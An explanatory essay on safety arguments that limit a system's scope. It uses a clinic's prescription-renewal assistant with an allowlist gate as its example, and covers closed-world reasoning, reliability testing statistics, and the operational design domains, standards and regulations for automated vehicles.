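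Enforcement also has to cover every route, which Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. The system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are wary of designs that reuse an earlier approval to save time, because the permission may have changed since. If the clinic removes a drug from its list on Monday, a gate that relies on last month's approval could still renew the drug on Tuesday, and so could a test interface that was never connected to the gate.

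The check must also test the right property. Sedgewick and colleagues consider a file's name too weak to use alone, because an attacker can give a malicious program the name of an approved one. A hash is much harder to fake, but it changes with every update, so the list needs constant updating. An assistant that accepts any message containing the word "renewal" would have the same weakness as a check on file names, because an out-of-scope request can also contain that word.

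### A permitted renewal for a patient with a new illness

Suppose the gate works perfectly. A man who has taken metformin, a common diabetes drug, for years asks the clinic's assistant for another three months' supply. Metformin is on the list, the dose is unchanged, and he is a registered patient. But his kidneys have begun to fail since his last blood test, and no doctor knows because he feels well. Failing kidneys can let metformin build up to dangerous levels.

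The clinic anticipated kidney problems, so its written conditions tell the assistant to renew metformin only if the patient has no kidney disease on record. The assistant finds none and sends the renewal. The gate admitted only a permitted request and the assistant followed the conditions exactly, but the renewal may still injure the patient, because he may have kidney disease that isn't on record. Enforcement closes the set of requests the assistant will carry out, but the patient's health can still change. The safety argument therefore also needs the premise that a renewal meeting the written conditions is safe enough.

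The condition about kidneys is a case of negation as failure. The assistant looks for a record of kidney disease, fails to find one and proceeds as if there were no disease. Apt and Bol distinguish this kind of reasoning from the timetable case, where the information is complete. In their standard example, people who learn that Tweety is a bird conclude that it can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when they learn that it is a penguin. A program can withdraw a conclusion just as easily, but the clinic can't take back tablets a patient has already swallowed.

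The clinic could reverse the condition and require a normal kidney test from the past six months. If the result were missing, the request would go to a clinician, so the clinic would no longer treat missing information as a sign of healthy kidneys. This applies the principle of fail-safe defaults to facts about the patient. More patients would wait for an appointment, and a man whose kidneys failed after a normal test would still get his tablets.

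This repair works only for conditions that somebody has thought to include. If another patient has started taking St John's wort, a herbal remedy that weakens several prescription drugs, and the clinic's form has no place for herbal remedies, her request looks the same as one from a patient who takes none. The gate must accept both requests or refuse both if they match in everything it checks, however different the patients are. Allowlisting software has a similar limitation. Sedgewick and colleagues note that most products check files in storage but do not ensure that they remain unaltered in memory, where programs run.

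A broad question such as "has anything about your health changed?" would cover herbal remedies and new symptoms without naming each one. But the answer depends on what patients know and choose to mention, so the man whose kidneys are failing without his knowledge would truthfully answer no.

### Treating part of a record as complete

The clinic does not have to treat its whole database as either open or closed. Database researchers use partial closure, in which someone states that the data are complete for particular topics only. Darari, Nutt and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Completeness and Soundness of SPARQL Queries*, give the crew of Apollo 11 and the founders of the EU as topics on which an otherwise incomplete source can be complete. For the clinic, a division might look like this:

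| Type of entry | What settles the fact | Meaning of a missing entry |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine on the approved list | The clinic's decision | Not approved |
| Registered patient | Formal sign-up | Not registered |
| Renewal sent by the assistant | Software that logs every renewal before sending it | Not sent |
| Illness | The patient's body, diagnosed or not | Unknown |
| Medicine bought elsewhere | The patient's own purchases | Unknown |

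An assistant built on this division could refuse an unlisted medicine outright, but it would have to treat a blank under "illness" as unknown. If the answer matters to the renewal, it would need positive evidence or a clinician.

Someone must still choose a default for topics that no one has classified. In *Turning The Partial-closed World Assumption Upside Down*, Razniewski, Savković and Nutt observe that earlier work assumed data were incomplete except in specified parts, and they study the reverse assumption, that data are complete except in specified parts. For a safety case, the older default is more cautious, for the same reason that an allowlist is. If the clinic forgets to classify a topic, the older default treats a blank under that topic as unknown, while the reverse treats it as a "no".

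Some topics are too vague for anyone to claim that a list is complete. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues define completeness by comparison with an ideal database that contains every true statement on the topic, which works for birthplaces but not for hobbies. Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate also count as hobbies. There is hardly any such vagueness in "medicines the clinic has approved", but there is some in "hazards of the prescription assistant", because people can divide or describe hazards in many ways.

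Treating incomplete information as complete can even produce a contradiction. Suppose a hospital letter reports that a patient is allergic to one of two antibiotics, without identifying which. The record doesn't prove an allergy to either drug, so under the closed-world assumption she is allergic to neither, which contradicts the letter. Reiter gives the abstract form of this case and proves that such contradictions cannot arise in Horn databases, which exclude such either-or statements. However, consistency alone doesn't make it safe to treat a record as complete, since the record of the man taking metformin contains no contradiction.

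### "Closed world" in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use "closed-world assumption" differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use it for the premise that training data, test data and the data a system receives in use are independent samples from one distribution. If that holds, a model's test results are a fair guide to how often it will err in use. Reiter's assumption is about what to conclude when a list lacks an entry, and either assumption can hold without the other. For example, the clinic's list of medicines might be complete while its patients begin to write in ways that the assistant's developers never tested.

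Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector in a self-driving car built for Europe to show how a model's competence can differ from its written scope. A Chinese sign is outside the car's operational design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may include too few examples of the rare sign for the model to learn it. Even with enough examples, the model may fail to learn a sign because of how its developers set up the training. The approved domain therefore contains regions where the model is unreliable, and checking that the car is still in Europe will not reveal them. So Hodge and colleagues treat an input as out of distribution if it is unfamiliar to the model, even when it falls within the approved domain.

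## Safety arguments built on a bounded scope

A rare road sign that a car's model never learned can be inside the car's approved domain, so the boundary of the domain gives no protection against it. A bounded-scope argument therefore needs more than a written scope. The short version of the clinic's argument left several things out, and in full it has six premises:

1. The written scope is precise enough to decide whether any given request belongs in it.
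2. Within the scope, the assistant meets its safety property, the statement of what it must or must not do. Here, it issues a renewal only when the patient's record meets the clinic's written conditions, and a renewal that meets them is safe enough.
3. The gate keeps the assistant within the scope.
4. The fallback, which is to pass the request to a clinician, is also safe.
5. The evidence comes from the conditions in which patients will use the assistant.
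6. Any change to the assistant, the scope or the surroundings reopens the case.

If all six hold, the clinic can conclude that the assistant is safe enough for its task, as long as somebody has decided how much harm is acceptable.

### Claims that depend on a boundary

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim that tie safety to a boundary. A constrained claim is that a system is safe under particular conditions. Their example is a system that is safe when it handles text-only inputs from internal data sources and its users are authorised employees. An envelope-constrained claim is that a system is safe while it stays within limits its developers have validated, and that when it detects it has left those limits, it moves to a safe state, for instance by halting or handing over to a person.

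The difference matters when a patient asks whether she can double her dose before a flight. If the assistant gives her bad advice, a constrained claim about renewals is still true because her question falls outside its conditions. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, has a top-level claim of this kind. The claim begins "While operating within its defined scope" and would remain true of a system that often operated outside that scope. An envelope-constrained claim is harder to support because it also covers the gate and the fallback.

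A developer can also remove an ability. Lee and colleagues call the resulting claims capability-limited, and one of their examples is a system that can run only approved tools. If the clinic's software cannot send an unlisted medicine to the pharmacy, the clinic can verify this by inspecting the software. If the safeguard is instead a model trained to refuse, the clinic needs other evidence, such as the results of attempts to make the model misbehave.

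Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that the most common form of AI safety case already combines a conditional claim with test results. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring and management after deployment, which is how a developer would find out that the conditions no longer held.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, think attention has wrongly shifted from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". A University of York method keeps the focus on use. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the safety argument for a robot, vehicle or medical device into two branches. One branch is meant to show that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context, and the other that it remains sufficiently safe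 outside it.

### Deciding what is in scope

A scope can be too vague to use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a delivery robot whose written scope includes "walls". If some of the walls are translucent, a laser sensor may not detect them, so the scope has to specify the material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too broad because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. But extra detail makes the analysis longer. Ten features with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations to consider, and five values each give nearly ten million.

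The clinic's scope has similar gaps. It's unclear whether "an unchanged dose" covers replacing two 5 mg tablets with one 10 mg tablet, or whether "a patient who already takes it" includes a man who stopped his tablets in the spring and now wants to restart them.

The clinic could check for such gaps before anyone builds a gate. Two clinicians would separately sort the same thousand past messages as in or out of scope. Suppose each marked about twenty as out of scope, but they disagreed about thirty messages. A claim that a gate misses 5 per cent of out-of-scope requests would then mean little, and the clinic would need to rewrite the scope first.

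A boundary can be complicated and still be precise. In one of the York examples, a system that looks for tumours in medical images is approved for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those are the ages its training data cover. Despite the gap, any computer with access to dates of birth can apply this rule. A rule that lets an agricultural robot work in rain but not in snow is much simpler, but it is hard to apply in sleet.

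### Where the harm comes from

Once the clinic can tell which requests are in scope, it can divide the expected harm into three parts:

expected harm = (in-scope requests × in-scope harm rate) + (out-of-scope requests the gate misses × their harm rate) + (out-of-scope requests the gate catches × fallback harm rate)

Suppose the clinic is a very large one that receives a million requests a year, of which 2 per cent are out of scope, and its gate misses 5 per cent of those. With invented but plausible harm rates, the sum looks like this:

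| Requests | Number a year | Harm rate | Expected harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 980,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 |
| Out of scope, missed by the gate | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10.00 |
| Out of scope, caught by the gate | 19,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 11.17 |

About 90 per cent of the remaining harm comes from the thousand requests that the gate misses, which are 0.1 per cent of the traffic. The gate is still well worth having, because the clinic would expect about 201 harms a year without it. But a developer who reports only how well the assistant handles renewals covers less than a tenth of the remaining harm.

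The sum also shows where to focus effort. Halving the in-scope harm rate would prevent about half a harm a year, and so would lowering the gate's miss rate from 5 to 4.75 per cent. The missed requests would cause more harm than all the renewals together until the miss rate fell below about 0.5 per cent.

The formula leaves out false refusals, which send in-scope requests to the fallback. Suppose the clinic makes the gate stricter, so that it misses only 1 per cent of out-of-scope requests but also rejects a tenth of the renewals it should accept. The expected harm falls to about four a year, and the clinicians receive six times as many requests as before. On these figures, the harm would return to its old level only if the gate wrongly rejected nine renewals in ten. By then the assistant would be almost useless, and the clinicians would have nearly fifty times their earlier workload, so their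 error rate would be unlikely to stay the same.

Two of the inputs are less stable than they look. The harm rate of 1 in 100 has to describe the requests the gate misses, which may differ from out-of-scope requests in general. A gate is likely to miss a request that resembles a renewal, such as one for "the same as last time, but the stronger ones". Patients may also try again. If a gate had an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each attempt, a patient who asked the same question in fourteen different ways would have a better than even chance of getting through.

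### Recognising the edge

The York method includes a stage on operation outside the approved context. The safety case has to show that the system detects when it is leaving its scope, has a strategy for staying sufficiently safe outside it, and remains safe while crossing the boundary in either direction.

Hawkins and colleagues assume that no system will recognise its boundary perfectly, so engineers need approximations and margins. A car approved for rain up to some intensity might detect that limit with the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the approved limit, so the car errs towards registering too early that it has left its scope. A drone approved for winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its limit.

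The clinic can't set a margin so easily because there is no unit for how far a message is from being a renewal. It could have the gate pass on every message it is uncertain about. That helps only if the gate tends to be uncertain when it is wrong, and Koopman's warning about overconfidence in unfamiliar situations applies to gates too.

Recognition can also fail because of timing. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider whether a system might recognise the boundary too late, or keep an old verdict for too long, when it is approaching the boundary, crossing it, or coming back. Conversations have the same problem. A patient may begin with a renewal, ask about her dose in her third message, and then return to the renewal. A gate that checks only the first message will miss the question about the dose, while one that stays closed after the third will refuse a legitimate request.

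Some crossings should never happen. In the York model, the clearest case is a system that starts acting autonomously while outside its scope. At the clinic, this could occur if a clinician took over a conversation about side effects and left it open, and the assistant then replied to the patient's next message.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that the mechanism that detects the edge of the domain needs its own assurance. A gate that compares a drug code with a list is ordinary software that engineers can inspect line by line. A gate that interprets free text probably uses a language model, which brings back the difficulty that the scope was meant to reduce. If the clinic uses the same model for the gate and the assistant, a message that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other.

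### A safe place to stop

Stopping is not always safe for a system that has left its scope. A drone that the wind has carried out to sea, for example, can't land where it is. A submersible that has gone too deep can return to its scope by rising, but a car in extreme weather may have no quick way back. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask for a "minimum risk strategy" for each system, based on what it is likely to encounter outside its scope.

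An action that is a sensible fallback in one situation can be hazardous in another. In one example from the guidance, an insulin pump that loses its link to a patient's health records may keep the infusion rate fixed until the link returns or a health professional steps in. Elsewhere, the guidance gives a pump that keeps its rate fixed while the patient's blood sugar rises as an example of a hazardous scenario.

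Handing control to a person has well-known weaknesses. In driving experiments that Hawkins and colleagues cite, people took around 35 seconds to steer a car steadily after taking over from automation. People are also poor at watching a system that rarely needs intervention, and they lose skills they seldom use. Handovers tend to come in difficult or unusual situations, when those skills matter most.

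A clinician can take longer to respond than a driver, but she still has to read the patient's history before she can answer safely. If the assistant handles all the routine renewals, she will see mostly awkward cases and may lose her sense of what an ordinary one looks like. The fallback's harm rate has to include the harm from her mistakes and from making patients wait.

### Three million requests without a harm

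The table gave the assistant an in-scope harm rate of one in a million. The simplest way to support such a figure is to run the assistant many times and observe no harm. Suppose each request causes harm with probability p, independently of the rest. The chance that n requests in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ, an expression that Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also use as their starting point. The number of requests needed follows in three steps:

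- If the true rate is p or worse, a clean run should be unlikely, with a chance of at most α. So (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α.
- Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p).
- For small p, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, which leaves n ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

For 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3. Demonstrating a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million independent requests without a harm, or a little over three years of the clinic's renewals. Demonstrating the fallback's rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 requests, but the gate catches only 19,000 a year, so gathering them would take almost sixteen years.

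Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing of such software would take far too long. For example, showing at the same confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. The clinic's target is much less demanding, because a prescription assistant makes one decision at a time and most wrong renewals do no lasting damage.

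The 95 per cent figure means that an assistant with a harm rate of one in a million or worse would pass the test at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that an assistant that passes is safe, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Salako and Zhao use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which works out the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with a partial belief. If an assessor starts out 50 per cent confident that the developers achieved a rate of one in ten million or better, three million clean requests would justify about 94 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than one in a million. If the assessor starts out only 10 per cent confident, the same evidence would justify about 62 per cent.

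Independence is the weaker assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that it can make these reliability assessments extremely optimistic. Failures often cluster because a system enters a difficult set of inputs and stays there for a while. An unreliable system can therefore have a long record without failures simply because it has not yet reached such inputs. In some of the scenarios Salako and Zhao analyse, a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with a few.

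Repeat prescriptions are especially prone to this. A patient who asks for the same tablets every month makes 36 requests in three years, so three million requests might come from about 83,000 people. For a harm that depends on a patient's other illnesses, the test is closer to 83,000 independent trials than to three million.

The clinic could save time by counting broken rules instead of injuries. If one in a hundred improper renewals injures someone, a harm rate of one in a million corresponds to one improper renewal in 10,000, and 30,000 requests with no improper renewals would be enough. A reviewer can also spot an improper renewal the same day, whereas an injury may take months to appear and the clinic may never connect it with the renewal. But this shorter test is valid only if the clinic's conditions are right. The renewal for the man with failing kidneys would pass, because his record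 met every condition.

### Drawing a fair sample

The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones. Engineers call the mix of demands that a system receives in use its operational profile. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that failure-free testing is informative only if the tests come from that profile, so three million successes on requests easier than the real ones would prove little.

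A narrow scope helps here more than anywhere else in the argument. The clinic has years of records showing who asked for renewals, what they asked for and how they worded it. It can sample requests at random from last year's messages and add extra ones for medicines that few patients use. The clinic would have no comparable collection for a scope like "answer questions about health", and nobody would have one for "help with anything".

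To show with 95 per cent confidence that the gate misses fewer than 0.5 per cent of out-of-scope requests, the clinic needs to test it on only about 600 such requests, and the gate has to catch them all. Finding 600 that represent the rest is harder. Hawkins and colleagues concede that engineers can analyse only the features of the outside world that they can imagine.

Real messages are a better source of out-of-scope requests than imagined ones. During a month in which clinicians answered everything, the clinic would receive about 1,700 out-of-scope requests among about 83,000 messages. People would have to read the messages to find them, because the gate can't identify the requests it misses. The sample would still represent only that month. A drug shortage or a news story could change what patients ask about, and once the gate was in use, patients would change how they ask as they learned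 which wordings get an answer.

A sample of 600 would probably also miss rare kinds of request. A kind that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the out-of-scope requests, or two a year, has only about a 6 per cent chance of appearing in the sample. If the gate missed both requests and each caused harm, they would add two harms a year, about twice as many as all 980,000 renewals cause. Rare dangers can also occur among in-scope requests, but the clinic has millions of those requests to sample, and the average one carries much less risk.

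### When the assistant changes

Lee and colleagues argue that changes such as retraining, fresh data and new tools can invalidate earlier evidence. They want a safety case to name the version it covers and to include a controlled process for updates, with a way to return to the old version. If the assistant's model changed every three months, a test that needed three years of live requests would never finish on any one version.

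Even a repair counts as a change. Suppose the assistant issues one improper renewal during its test, and the developer corrects the fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the repair made no difference than to restart the test from zero. In the simple calculation above, a test that allows for one harm needs about 4.7 million requests instead of three million.

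The clinic can avoid some of the waiting by replaying old requests through the new version, which could process three million stored messages in far less than three years. Software could check each result against the written conditions, but a replay can't show how patients would respond to the new version's questions or whether anyone would come to harm. Salako and Zhao also describe earlier work in which the old system's record can support claims about a new one if there is evidence that the new one is no worse. The clinic would need separate evidence of that, and a higher average score would not be enough if the new version also made a new kind of mistake.

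A change in the surroundings is easier to overlook because nobody has to approve it. The clinic might take over another practice whose patients are much older, while the assistant and its written scope stay the same. The York guidance covers only work done before deployment and leaves safety management during operation to other processes. A clinic that followed it would still have to decide who watches for such changes and what would make them suspend the assistant.

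### The hazard list inside the boundary

The main objection to bounded-scope arguments is that their safety property comes from hazard analysis, so a critic could fairly call them hazard-list arguments about a smaller system. The clinic's conditions mention kidney disease only because someone already knew of the danger. In SACE, too, engineers define the scope, identify the hazardous scenarios within it, and then write safety requirements to address them. For example, a car has to keep its distance from the vehicle in front because someone identified the danger of running into it.

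The objection is right about where the safety property comes from. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that the list inside the boundary may be incomplete, because an open environment such as a city street has too many scenarios to specify.

But the size of the system affects the analysis. Suppose doctors prescribe 2,000 medicines, and the clinic wants to check for interactions in every pair that includes a medicine on its list. With 190 medicines on the list, there are about 362,000 such pairs. Cutting the list to 20 leaves about 40,000, which is still a lot of work. If the clinic also accepts only patients who take nothing outside those 20, there are 190 pairs, and a pharmacist could review them all within a few weeks. Restricting the patients therefore reduces the number of pairs by a larger factor than restricting the medicines, but it relies on accurate records of what patients take.

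Bloomfield and Rushby similarly argue that an AI system's hazards depend largely on the domain its developers choose for it, so engineers can anticipate the hazards of a specific function much better than those of a general-purpose model. They use medical advice to illustrate how a narrower function can remove hazards. Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system, and recommend setting boundaries while continuing to search for hazards.

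A narrow scope also allows a check that doesn't depend on the hazard list. Following a representative sample of renewals for long enough to detect injuries measures harm whatever its cause. Counting broken rules takes less time but misses whatever the hazard analysis missed. The injury count would reveal a serious gap in that analysis if the gap caused harm often enough.

Neither test finds hazards that are individually very rare, and narrowing the scope does not always remove them. Suppose the assistant's remaining risk of one harm per million renewals is spread evenly over 10,000 rare hazards, each tied to a particular medicine. If the clinic kept a random tenth of the medicines on its list, about 1,000 of those hazards would remain. The assistant would also handle about a tenth as many renewals, so the risk per renewal would not change. It would cause fewer injuries in total only because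 clinicians would be handling the other renewals.

Narrowing the scope reduces the risk of each renewal when the clinic excludes the requests where hazards are concentrated. To do that, the clinic needs a feature that correlates with danger and that the gate can check. One candidate is the number of medicines a patient takes. Sending anyone who takes more than five to a clinician would exclude many rare interactions, including some that no pharmacist has described. It would not help a man with failing kidneys who takes only metformin.

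## How operational design domains are written and enforced for driving

Engineers define a self-driving vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) by conditions such as rainfall, daylight and road type, which are easy to check and tend to vary with danger. The number of medicines a patient takes would suit the clinic as a boundary for much the same reasons.

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard better known as J3016. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, "is specifically designed to function". These can include limits on weather, place, time of day, road type and traffic. One example in the standard is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight,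 at up to 25 mph. A car with separate features for motorways and parking has an ODD for each, and a feature works as designed only when all the conditions in its ODD hold.

This definition describes what the designers intended, which may differ from what the vehicle can do. SAE International notes that a company may also draw the boundary for business reasons, such as revenue. The vehicle might drive well in a city that its ODD leaves out, and somebody still has to show that it is safe in the cities the ODD includes.

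### Ten lines for a hospital shuttle

The British specification PAS 1883 and the international standard ISO 34503 both sort operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning things that move. In a draft of the ISO standard, *Road Vehicles* (2022), scenery covers anything with a fixed position, even a bridge that opens for ships. Environmental conditions include the data connection as well as the weather, and dynamic elements include the vehicle itself. ISO published the final version, *Road Vehicles* (2023), in August 2023.

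AVSC, an industry consortium, recommends identifying the road network first, then describing its infrastructure and the constraints within it. For an imaginary driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital, the result might look like this:

1. Default: anything not listed is outside the ODD.
2. Scenery: the mapped 4 km route between the station and the hospital.
3. Scenery: paved roads with one lane in each direction and visible kerbs.
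4. Scenery: no roadworks or temporary lanes.
5. Environment: between sunrise and sunset.
6. Environment: rainfall below 2.5 mm an hour, and no snow or ice.
7. Environment: visibility of at least 200 metres.
8. Environment: a working data connection to the control room.
9. Moving objects: cars, lorries, buses, cyclists and pedestrians.
10. The shuttle itself: at most 40 km/h, or 25 km/h in rain.

The most important line of an operational design domain (ODD) is the first, which sets whether conditions the document doesn't mention are allowed. ASAM, an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, calls an ODD restrictive if it excludes these conditions by default and permissive if it includes them. If a permissive ODD omitted lane width, it would imply that an ordinary car could handle a lane 1.5 metres wide. ASAM therefore recommends a restrictive default for the whole document,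 though individual lines can make exceptions.

Line 6 needs a number because, under the ISO draft, a broad condition covers every narrower one within it, so "rain" alone would include a cloudburst. Line 10 makes one condition depend on another, as in the draft's example of a vehicle that may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the numerical limits of the ODD for an automated valet-parking system by starting with a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian who was hidden behind an object. It traces the events that could lead to the collision and attaches measurable conditions to each, including fog, lighting and speed, so the boundary of the ODD also depends on a hazard list.

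Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also adjust the limits automatically, using a method that learns rules from simulated drives. A person should check the learned rules, because two of the published ones conflict. Under certain light and visibility conditions, one rule places every speed above about 44 km/h outside the ODD, while another places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. A car doing 60 km/h in dry weather under those conditions would therefore be both inside and outside the ODD.

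### The domain, the road and the test

People often use "ODD" for the world the vehicle drives in, but the ODD is only a specification. The ISO draft has separate terms for the real conditions, which make it easier to see where a specification and a road differ:

| Term | Meaning | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions the system is designed for | The ten lines above |
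| Target operational domain | Real conditions it may meet where it is deployed | The route all year, including snow and roadworks |
| Current operational domain | Real conditions at this moment | Rain at 3 mm an hour, with a cyclist ahead |
| Test scenario | A particular course of events | A cyclist swerves around a parked van as the shuttle approaches |

A scenario describes how road users behave, which an ODD generally does not. The word "cyclists" in line 9 allows an unlimited number of scenarios, from a child wobbling along the kerb to a courier running a red light. Passing a hundred cyclist tests shows that the shuttle can handle those hundred and perhaps others like them. The ISO draft calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and beyond it, where the system should not start driving.

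Comparing an ODD with the target domain can reveal a mismatch before deployment. In ASAM's example, a city has cyclists, fog, snow and heavy traffic, but a vehicle's ODD excludes all four, so the vehicle is not allowed to enter the city in automated mode. Excluding fog from an ODD is not a defect in itself, but a shuttle service in a foggy valley would be unable to operate for much of the winter.

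### Noticing the boundary

While driving, the system has to measure current conditions, compare them with the ODD and, according to the ISO draft, predict an approaching boundary early enough to act. The shuttle could check sunset with a clock and its position with a map. Rainfall needs a sensor, and roadworks probably need a camera and software that recognises cones, signs and fresh tarmac. The shuttle could be nearly certain about line 5 and badly wrong about line 4, although all ten lines look equally definite on paper.

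Developers can also build the monitor and the boundary together. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives an operational design domain from data in a form that can also warn when a system is about to leave it. Such a monitor still can't measure a condition that no variable in the data represents.

Engineers disagree about how strict the boundary should be while the vehicle is moving. ASAM wants every situation to be either inside or outside it, so that software can decide which. SAE International allows more latitude. In its example, a motorway feature requires visible lane lines. If the lines disappear briefly, the system continues by following the map and the vehicle in front, and it asks the driver to take over only if they are missing for longer. Under J3016, the system determines when such a change calls for a fallback.

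That latitude avoids needless handovers, but it makes the boundary harder to audit. If the system determines which gaps in the lane lines matter, an inspector can't tell from the ODD whether the system should have stopped. A better solution, from the ISO draft, is to write the tolerance into the ODD. For example, a developer could permit up to two minutes of heavy rain, and an inspector could check the log against that limit.

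### Leaving the domain

What happens at the boundary of an operational design domain (ODD) depends on the level of automation. SAE International defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and only the top three cover systems that do all the driving while switched on. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them, and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert. A Level 4 system must be able to reach safety without a person's help. A Level 5 system has no such ODD limits, because its designers intend it to drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

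Mercedes's Drive Pilot was designed for Level 3 driving under limited conditions. Slides from the German Aerospace Center (Shakeri, 2024) list these as at least two lanes, no tunnels, visible lane markings and speeds up to 60 km/h. The car prompts its driver to take over in heavy rain, heavy fog, snowstorms or adverse traffic, and at construction sites.

The hospital shuttle has no driver, so it would need to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and the driving that gets the shuttle there is called a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The shuttle might pull into a lay-by, stop in its lane or return to the depot. Its designers could also let it continue in a degraded mode, for instance at 15 km/h, if the remaining risk were acceptable.

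J3016 explicitly allows the manoeuvre to take place outside the ODD. Suppose the rain rises above 2.5 mm an hour when the nearest lay-by is 500 metres away. At 25 km/h, the shuttle needs about 72 seconds to get there, all of it in heavier rain than its designers approved for normal service. Its safety case therefore needs evidence about braking and detecting pedestrians in that rain. Stopping at once would avoid driving in those conditions, but it could block an ambulance on a road to a hospital.

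With the kind of safety margin the York guidance recommends, the shuttle would often be parked before the rain reached the limit. However, it would also cancel more trips, and a sudden downpour could still exceed the limit while the shuttle was driving. J3016 distinguishes this from a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle makes a controlled stop because the driving system has failed completely or a Level 3 driver has not responded.

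### Approval for a place and a set of conditions

Regulators have written the same idea into law, though they divide the work of setting the boundary differently. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car's speed and keep it in its lane for long periods without driver input. The regulation sets outer limits, and the manufacturer defines each system's operational design domain (ODD) within them. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h and to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

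California gave manufacturers more freedom to choose the boundary. Under the deployment rules it adopted in 2018, a manufacturer identifies the ODD in its permit application and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive autonomously outside it. For conditions such as fog, snow and wet roads, the manufacturer must identify those its vehicles cannot handle, and may explain how a vehicle would disengage safely when it encounters them. Treating these conditions differently is sensible because software can keep a vehicle inside an approved district, but the weather there can change during a trip.

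Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises self-driving vehicles. A vehicle qualifies only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the locations and circumstances in which its developer intends it to travel. In 2025, ministers said they aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027.

Under all three regimes, a company that shows its cars are safe on a dry motorway is not thereby allowed to run them on a wet high street. A regulator can judge a boundary only if the company describes it well, so AVSC wants manufacturers to be specific enough for regulators and road operators as well as customers. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (2025), a survey of the research, finds few established methods for ODDs, even though standards and laws now treat them as fundamental to safety assurance.

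### An attempt to list everything

In 2017, American federal guidance listed the contents of an operational design domain (ODD) as road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, tried to list those other constraints, drawing on their experience with autonomous vehicle projects.

One operational design domain (ODD) list has eight groups and includes the slope and grip of the road, electromagnetic interference, the freshness of the map, and the customs drivers use to negotiate with one another. A vehicle that moves between countries may encounter blue stop signs or sideways traffic lights. Three more lists cover the objects and events the vehicle must respond to, its own manoeuvres, and its faults and limitations. The objects and events include funeral processions, draft animals,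 street dining, and chairs put out to reserve parking spaces.

In principle, a developer has to consider every combination of entries from the four lists, and either show that the vehicle can handle it or exclude it. If each list had only 30 entries, there would be 810,000 combinations. Koopman and Fratrik warn against dismissing the unlikely ones. A combination that arises once in ten million miles would still occur about three times a month in a fleet that drives a million miles a day.

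They describe their list as "almost certainly incomplete" and add that handling every item on it would not be enough to establish safety. The list mainly helps developers avoid overlooking things that others already know about. According to ASAM, PAS 1883 includes a similar caveat about its attributes. ASAM treats completeness as relative to a chosen vocabulary. An ODD is complete if it places every condition in that vocabulary either inside or outside the domain, but the vocabulary never covers the whole world.

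A restrictive default excludes any condition the ODD's vocabulary lacks, but the shuttle can enforce that exclusion only if it detects that the condition is unlisted. For example, line 1 of the shuttle's ODD excludes a funeral procession on horseback, even though nobody thought of one. If the software classifies the horses as slow cars, it will not detect that the shuttle is outside its ODD, and the shuttle will not stop for the procession.

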